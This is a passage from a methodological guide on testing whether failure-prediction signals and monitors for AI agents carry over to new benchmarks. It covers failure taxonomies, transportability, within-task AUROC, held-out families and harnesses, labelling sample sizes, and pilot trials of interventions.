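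Runs that skip verification don't always fail. Of AgentLens's 122 Lucky Passes, 19 were short runs that included no verification but still passed the benchmark's tests.

### General and task-specific criteria compared

Cemri and colleagues compared the fixed MAST list with AdaMAST's task-specific lists in three uses. In the first, an automated search reads diagnoses of an agent's failures and rewrites the agent. In the second, an agent pauses during its run to check itself against the list. In the third, a judge uses the list to choose the best of five runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

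| Use | No list | MAST | AdaMAST | AdaMAST's lead over MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an agent, OlympiadBench | 87.9 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 16 of 655 problems |
| Self-checks in Claude Code, SWE-bench | 64.0 | 67.3 | 70.7 | 5 of 150 runs |
| Self-checks in SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 60 | 68 | 70 | 1 of 50 runs |
| Choosing runs by Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench | 71.2 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 4 of 89 tasks |
| Choosing runs by Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 61.2 | 69.0 | 72.4 | 3 of 89 tasks |
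| Choosing runs by ForgeCode, Terminal-Bench | 86.5 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 1 of 89 tasks |

("No list" means free-form feedback or judging, except in the second row, where the agent had no added self-checks.)

The task-specific list did better every time, but mostly by only a handful of runs. Its largest lead, counted in problems, was on OlympiadBench, and that result comes from a single search with each list. MAST was usually better than no list, although for Terminus-2 the judge did better without it.

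Cemri and colleagues also tried lists from the wrong domain, which tests whether the leads come from fitting the task. For choosing among Terminus-2's command-line runs, a list derived from olympiad problems did slightly better (74.2 percent) than one derived from command-line tasks (73.0 percent). AdaMAST's lead over MAST in choosing among runs therefore can't be due to categories specific to command-line work. Cemri and colleagues suggest that the judge also learns from general features, such as how many errors a run contains, and can ignore categories that don't help.

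The match mattered more when the search used the list directly to rewrite an agent. On 40 science and engineering questions, the average score was 37.8 percent with the matching list, compared with 35.6 and 33.3 percent with lists from two other domains, a difference of only one or two questions.

Task-specific categories may also be closer to how experts describe failures. Four language models labelled 117 runs from TRAIL, once with AdaMAST's categories and once with TRAIL's own. Agreement with the experts on three broad areas of failure was 0.682 with AdaMAST's categories and 0.516 with TRAIL's. The experts had labelled the runs with TRAIL's categories, which should have favoured TRAIL. But AdaMAST appears to have derived its categories from the same runs, though without seeing the labels. The 0.682 also depends on counting a failure when any one of the four models reports it. If two must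 report it, agreement falls to 0.500.

Finer categories are harder to apply consistently. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models labelled the same 523 passages with an action and a more specific sub-action. All three chose the same pair for 330 of them, or 63 percent. Agreement on the broad actions alone was higher, including on runs from a different model.

A long list can also make a judge too strict. Cemri and colleagues had language models predict whether runs on maths problems would succeed. When the models first had to go through the failure categories one by one, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) dropped by 0.13 to 0.24. The models predicted failure too often, finding real flaws in runs that succeeded anyway. They still ranked the runs well, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.92.

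But general criteria can hide differences that matter when fixing an agent. The experts' categories for WebShop include "inefficient plan". AutoTraceGT found a more specific problem within that category, in which the agent switches rapidly between turning pages and restarting its search without using what it has seen. Lu and colleagues point out that this problem needs a different fix from other kinds of inefficiency. Similarly, AdaMAST's list for Terminal-Bench has a category for agents that don't notice when a command for managing services fails inside a container. A reviewer who asked only whether the agent ignored an error might catch this, but only if they recognised the command's output as an error.

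The *NorthCUA Technical Report* combines both kinds of criteria for agents that operate a computer. Specific questions, written from each request, cover whether the agent did what the user asked. General questions cover how it worked, including whether it took unnecessary detours or made unintended changes, and whether the agent or its environment caused a failure. Cemri and colleagues found that general failures such as looping recur across domains much more often than complete lists of failures do, which fits this division.

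## How to test whether a signal carries over

A signal can score well on a second benchmark for reasons that won't hold on a third. Each test in the table rules out one such reason. The first two tests can use runs from the old benchmark, so a team can drop a weak signal before paying for labels on the new one.

| Test | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one task by one agent | The signal only separates hard tasks from easy ones |
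| A baseline that sees only the task description | The signal adds nothing to a guess made before the run |
| Holding out whole task families | The signal works only on the kinds of task used to develop it |
| Holding out models and harnesses separately | The signal depends on one model's habits or one harness's format |
| Fresh human labels on the new task | The flags no longer mean what they meant before |
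| A trial of the action | Acting on the signal does more harm than good |

### What has to stay the same

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers usually list threats to generalisation but rarely state the assumptions under which a result would carry over. Their theory of transportability sets out those assumptions. In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and the goal is to estimate its average effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, New York's average effect is the average of the Los Angeles effects, weighted by the share of New Yorkers in each age group.

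Most of the theory concerns the effects of treatments, but *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) extends it to purely statistical relations, such as the link between a signal and failure. Let *z* be whatever differs between the old and new settings, such as task difficulty. Then

P_new(fail | signal) = sum over *z* of P(fail | signal, *z*) × P_new(*z* | signal).

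The first term is the failure rate on the old benchmark among runs with the same signal and the same *z*. The second is the share of each value of *z* among runs with that signal in the new setting. The formula is valid only if the first term is the same in both settings.

Suppose the signal is run length and *z* is task difficulty. Runs on easy tasks fail 10 percent of the time and runs on hard tasks fail 80 percent of the time, regardless of length. On easy tasks 20 percent of runs are long, and on hard tasks 80 percent are. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, 80 percent of long runs come from hard tasks, so long runs fail 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 = 66 percent of the time. Only 20 percent of short runs come from hard tasks, so short runs fail 24 percent of the time. These two failure rates change with the mix of easy and hard tasks.

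| Share of hard tasks | Long runs that fail | Short runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 14% |
| 50% | 66% | 24% |
| 80% | 76% | 45% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

A monitor that flags long runs has its highest precision in the last row, but run length doesn't help predict failure there, because short runs fail just as often as long ones.

The formula predicts all these rows from the first benchmark's failure rates, so for the new benchmark a team needs only the difficulty and length of each run, not its outcome. But if the new benchmark is also run with a better agent that fails only half the hard tasks, the first term changes. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the formula would still predict that 66 percent of long runs fail, when the true figure is 42 percent.

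The condition can also fail because *z* is only a stand-in for what matters. Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which is correlated with age but does not itself change the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, people with the same skill have different ages in the two cities, so the treatment affects them differently. An evaluator who uses the length of a task's description as a stand-in for difficulty could make the same mistake. Suppose 90 percent of tasks with long descriptions are hard on the old benchmark, but only 30 percent are on the new one. With the failure rates above, tasks with long descriptions fail 73 percent of the time on the old benchmark and 31 percent on the new one.

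Factors other than difficulty may also differ. If stuck agents produce long runs, length helps predict failure even among hard tasks. But in a harness that doubles the length of every run, most long runs would be ordinary ones, and a smaller share of the long runs on hard tasks would fail. The evaluator would then need to measure length relative to what is normal for that harness.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that data on the measured variables aren't always enough to determine which formula is right, because different causes can produce the same data. An evaluator has to know something about how the two settings differ, or label some runs in the new setting and compare the failure rates directly.

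### Repeated runs of one task by one agent

In the example above, length predicts failure only through task difficulty. Running each task several times on the original benchmark would reveal this, because long and short attempts at the same task would fail equally often. The within-task AUROC is the measure to report, because the pooled figure can hide it almost completely.

Only tasks with both a success and a failure count towards it. If an agent solves a task with probability *q*, the chance that *r* attempts include both outcomes is

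1 − *q*^*r* − (1 − *q*)^*r*.

If an agent solves a task half the time, five attempts have a 94 percent chance of including both a success and a failure. The chance falls to 41 percent if the agent solves the task nine times out of ten, and ten attempts raise it to 65 percent. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tasks of medium difficulty, and the signal could behave differently on tasks that the agent nearly always solves or fails.

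Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues check whether a within-task result could be due to chance by shuffling the outcomes among the runs of each task, which keeps each task's number of failures the same. A signal that carries information about the run should score higher with the real outcomes than with nearly all the shuffled ones. For confidence intervals, they resample whole tasks instead of single runs because runs of the same task resemble each other.

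A finding of no signal also needs to be checked. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested their software before concluding that a model's activations carried little information about the outcome. The software reached an AUROC of 1.000 when given a feature that encoded the answer, and stayed near 0.5 with random noise or shuffled labels. A broken analysis would probably have failed one of these checks.

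Weak signals take many runs to detect. For one of the two models in that experiment, 5,000 runs on 500 tasks left 142 usable tasks with both outcomes, enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 four times out of five. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many tasks, which means about 20,000 runs.

### A baseline that sees only the task description

Many existing datasets have only one attempt per task, so a team can't compare attempts at the same task. It can still train a second predictor on the task description alone and compare it with the monitor on tasks that neither was trained on. If the monitor does no better, there is no evidence that watching the run improves the prediction.

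The baseline has to be good. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' baseline had a pooled AUROC of only about 0.6. They also cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that reached 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified from the problem statement alone, and 0.841 when it also used other features of the task. Part of the gap comes from differences in the data, but a monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 would look useful compared with the first baseline and not with the second.

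It also helps to add the signal to the baseline and measure the gain. On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added features of the complete run to their difficulty oracle, which raised its pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923. The Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) stayed at 0.103, so the features improved the ranking but hardly improved the probabilities. A monitor that stops runs at 95 percent confidence depends on those probabilities.

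Beating the task-description baseline is weaker evidence than a good within-task result. During a run, the agent may find that a task is harder than its description suggests, for instance because the relevant code spans twenty files. A monitor that picks this up would beat the baseline even if it couldn't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

### Holding out whole task families

Holding out individual tasks, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did, shows only whether a predictor works on new tasks of the same kind. To test transfer to a new kind of task, the evaluator has to hold out whole families of tasks, for example by training on coding and customer service and testing on web browsing. The evaluator must also not use the held-out family to choose the features, the threshold or when to stop training.

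Software engineers ran a large test of this kind long before AI agents. They train models on a project's history to predict which parts of its code contain bugs. A new project has no history, so they would like to use a model trained on another project. *Cross-project defect prediction* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) tested 622 combinations of a training project and a test project, using 28 datasets from 12 software systems. Only 21 combinations (3.4 percent) succeeded, which Zimmermann's slides on the study define as having precision, recall and accuracy all above 0.75.

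That standard is strict. The slides also list six kinds of predictor from an earlier study that trained and tested them within one project, and only two had both precision and recall above 0.75. So 3.4 percent should be compared with a within-project rate well below 100 percent, though transfer was clearly poor.

The researchers conclude that sharing a domain or a development process isn't enough for accurate predictions. For example, Firefox and Internet Explorer are both web browsers. A model trained on Firefox found bugs in Internet Explorer with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88, but a model trained on Internet Explorer had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of only 0.04 on Firefox. Across all combinations, predictions between projects from the same domain had higher accuracy but no significant difference in precision or recall.

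Zimmermann doesn't explain why a model trained on Internet Explorer failed on Firefox, and leaves to future work whether other code measures would have helped. The paper does report characteristics associated with better or worse transfer, such as whether both projects used code reviews, and includes decision trees to help choose a training project. The characteristics and trees came from the same 12 systems, so they need testing on others. For agents, the study suggests testing transfer in both directions and not assuming that two benchmarks are interchangeable just because both involve, say, web browsing.

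### Why the number of families matters most

The 622 predictions amount to fewer than 622 independent tests because they come from 12 systems, and the datasets include six versions of one system and four of another. Agent studies have the same problem when they report tens of thousands of runs from three benchmarks.

Suppose an evaluator measures a signal's AUROC on *k* families, with *n* runs in each. If *F* is the variance of the true AUROC between families and *R*/*n* is the variance that comes from having only *n* runs in a family, then

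variance of the average AUROC = *F*/*k* + *R*/(*k* × *n*).

More runs shrink only the second part. Generalizability theory makes the same point about measuring a model on too few tasks.

Say the AUROC averages 0.70 and varies between families with a standard deviation of 0.10. With three families and unlimited runs in each, the 95 percent interval for the average is still about 0.25 either way, so the data can't even rule out an average below 0.5. With ten families it shrinks to 0.07. (Both figures assume that the families are a random sample and that their values follow a bell curve.)

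A team moving to a new benchmark needs to know how well the signal works on that benchmark, not how well it works on average. Even with results from ten families, the AUROC on the next family could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.94. An evaluator should therefore report the result for each family, including the worst, and a team should still test the signal on its own tasks.

Agreement in direction is also weak evidence when there are few families. If a signal were equally likely to point either way in each family, it would point the same way in every family a quarter of the time with three families and about 3 percent of the time with six.

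### Holding out models and harnesses separately

If a team validates a signal on model A in harness 1 and it then fails on model B in harness 2, the team won't know whether the model or the harness was responsible. It can find out by also running A in harness 2 and B in harness 1, on the same tasks. If the signal's AUROC drops for both models in harness 2 but for neither in harness 1, the harness is the likely cause, and the team may only need to define the signal differently, for instance by matching the new harness's tool names.

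Public data often lack these combinations. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* discarded every harness that had run only one model, because such data can't separate the model's tendencies from the harness's influence. Its minimum of four shared models is low for any single pair of task types, because a correlation across four models must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

The test is also harder when the held-out model differs more from the training models. Leaving out one GPT model while training on several others is easier than leaving out every model from one developer. StopLoss, trained on GPT runs, caught none of Claude's failures on SWE-bench Verified. A team that expects to switch to another developer's models should hold out all of one developer's models when testing.

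### Fresh human labels on the new task

Researchers can use outcome labels to test whether a signal predicts failure, but to check whether a scanner for refusals still finds refusals, they need people to read runs from the new task. Dubois and colleagues advise that these readers see the runs in random order, without knowing the scanner's output or the result the researchers expect. They recommend several readers for matters of judgement, such as whether a reply is harmful.

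They list the right number of labels as an open question, and labelled a quarter of their own dataset for lack of a firmer rule. Simple arithmetic gives some guidance. If a share *p* of *n* labelled flags is correct, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

At an observed precision of 90 percent, the margin of error is about 11 points either way with 30 labelled flags, about 6 with 100, and 3 with nearly 400. The formula behind these margins is rough for small samples, and a better one gives a range of 74 to 97 percent when 27 of 30 flags are correct. Thirty labels are therefore enough to detect a drop in a scanner's precision from 90 percent to 50, but not a drop to 80.

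These margins assume that the flags are independent. If 100 flags come from ten tasks, and the flags on any one task tend to be all correct or all incorrect, the sample is closer to ten independent labels than to 100. It is better to label a few flags from each of many tasks.

A scanner can miss many cases even when a check of some unflagged runs finds none. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 runs, 45 of them correctly. A reader then checks 100 of the 950 unflagged runs and finds no missed cases. About 3 percent of the unflagged runs, or 28 runs, could still be missed cases, so the scanner's recall could be as low as 62 percent (45 of 73).

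An evaluator who samples each category of the scanner's answers separately has to weight each category by its share of all runs to estimate how common a behaviour is. Without weighting, a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs in this example would suggest that 45 percent of all runs show the behaviour, when the scanner found it in 4.5 percent.

### A trial of the action

If the signal is meant to trigger an action, such as a warning to the agent, the last test is to try that action. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) recommends a small pilot to estimate *r*, the share of failing runs that the action rescues, and *d*, the share of successful runs that it ruins. By the formula in the first section, the action helps only if the agent's failure rate is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). In the ALFWorld pilot, *r* was 12 percent and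 *d* was 56 percent, so the action would help only if the agent failed more than 82 percent of the time. When *d* is larger than *r*, the paper advises letting runs finish and choosing among the results.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. With 50 runs and ALFWorld's failure rate of 89 percent, only five or six runs would have succeeded without the action, so the estimate of *d* would be based on just those runs. The estimated gain of 4 to 5 points would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

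Chance can also make *r* and *d* look too large. If an agent solves a task half the time, a second attempt will fix half of its failures without any help. The pilot therefore needs a comparison group. A simple design is to leave the monitor's alarms unchanged but take the action on only a random half of the flagged runs.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. A loss of 26 points, like the one on HotpotQA, shows up reliably with roughly 60 runs in each group. But *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* finds that gains stay at about 1 to 3 points even under favourable conditions. If about half the runs succeed, confirming a 3-point gain takes more than 4,000 runs per group, or fewer if both groups attempt the same tasks. A small pilot can therefore show a team that an action is seriously harmful, but it usually can't confirm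 a small benefit.

If a signal will be used to stop runs, a team can first replay old runs and count what stopping would have saved and lost. The replay should include simpler policies for comparison. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' simulation, a policy that only stopped runs early solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks by their expected difficulty and cost. The early-stopping policy also did no better than taking tasks in turn.

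The replay should also reproduce the monitor's actual mistakes. When the simulated monitor made most of its errors on hard tasks, the within-task AUROC needed for stopping to be worthwhile rose from 0.84–0.93 to 0.90–1.00. Replay doesn't work for warnings or other advice, because old runs contain no record of how the agent would have reacted.
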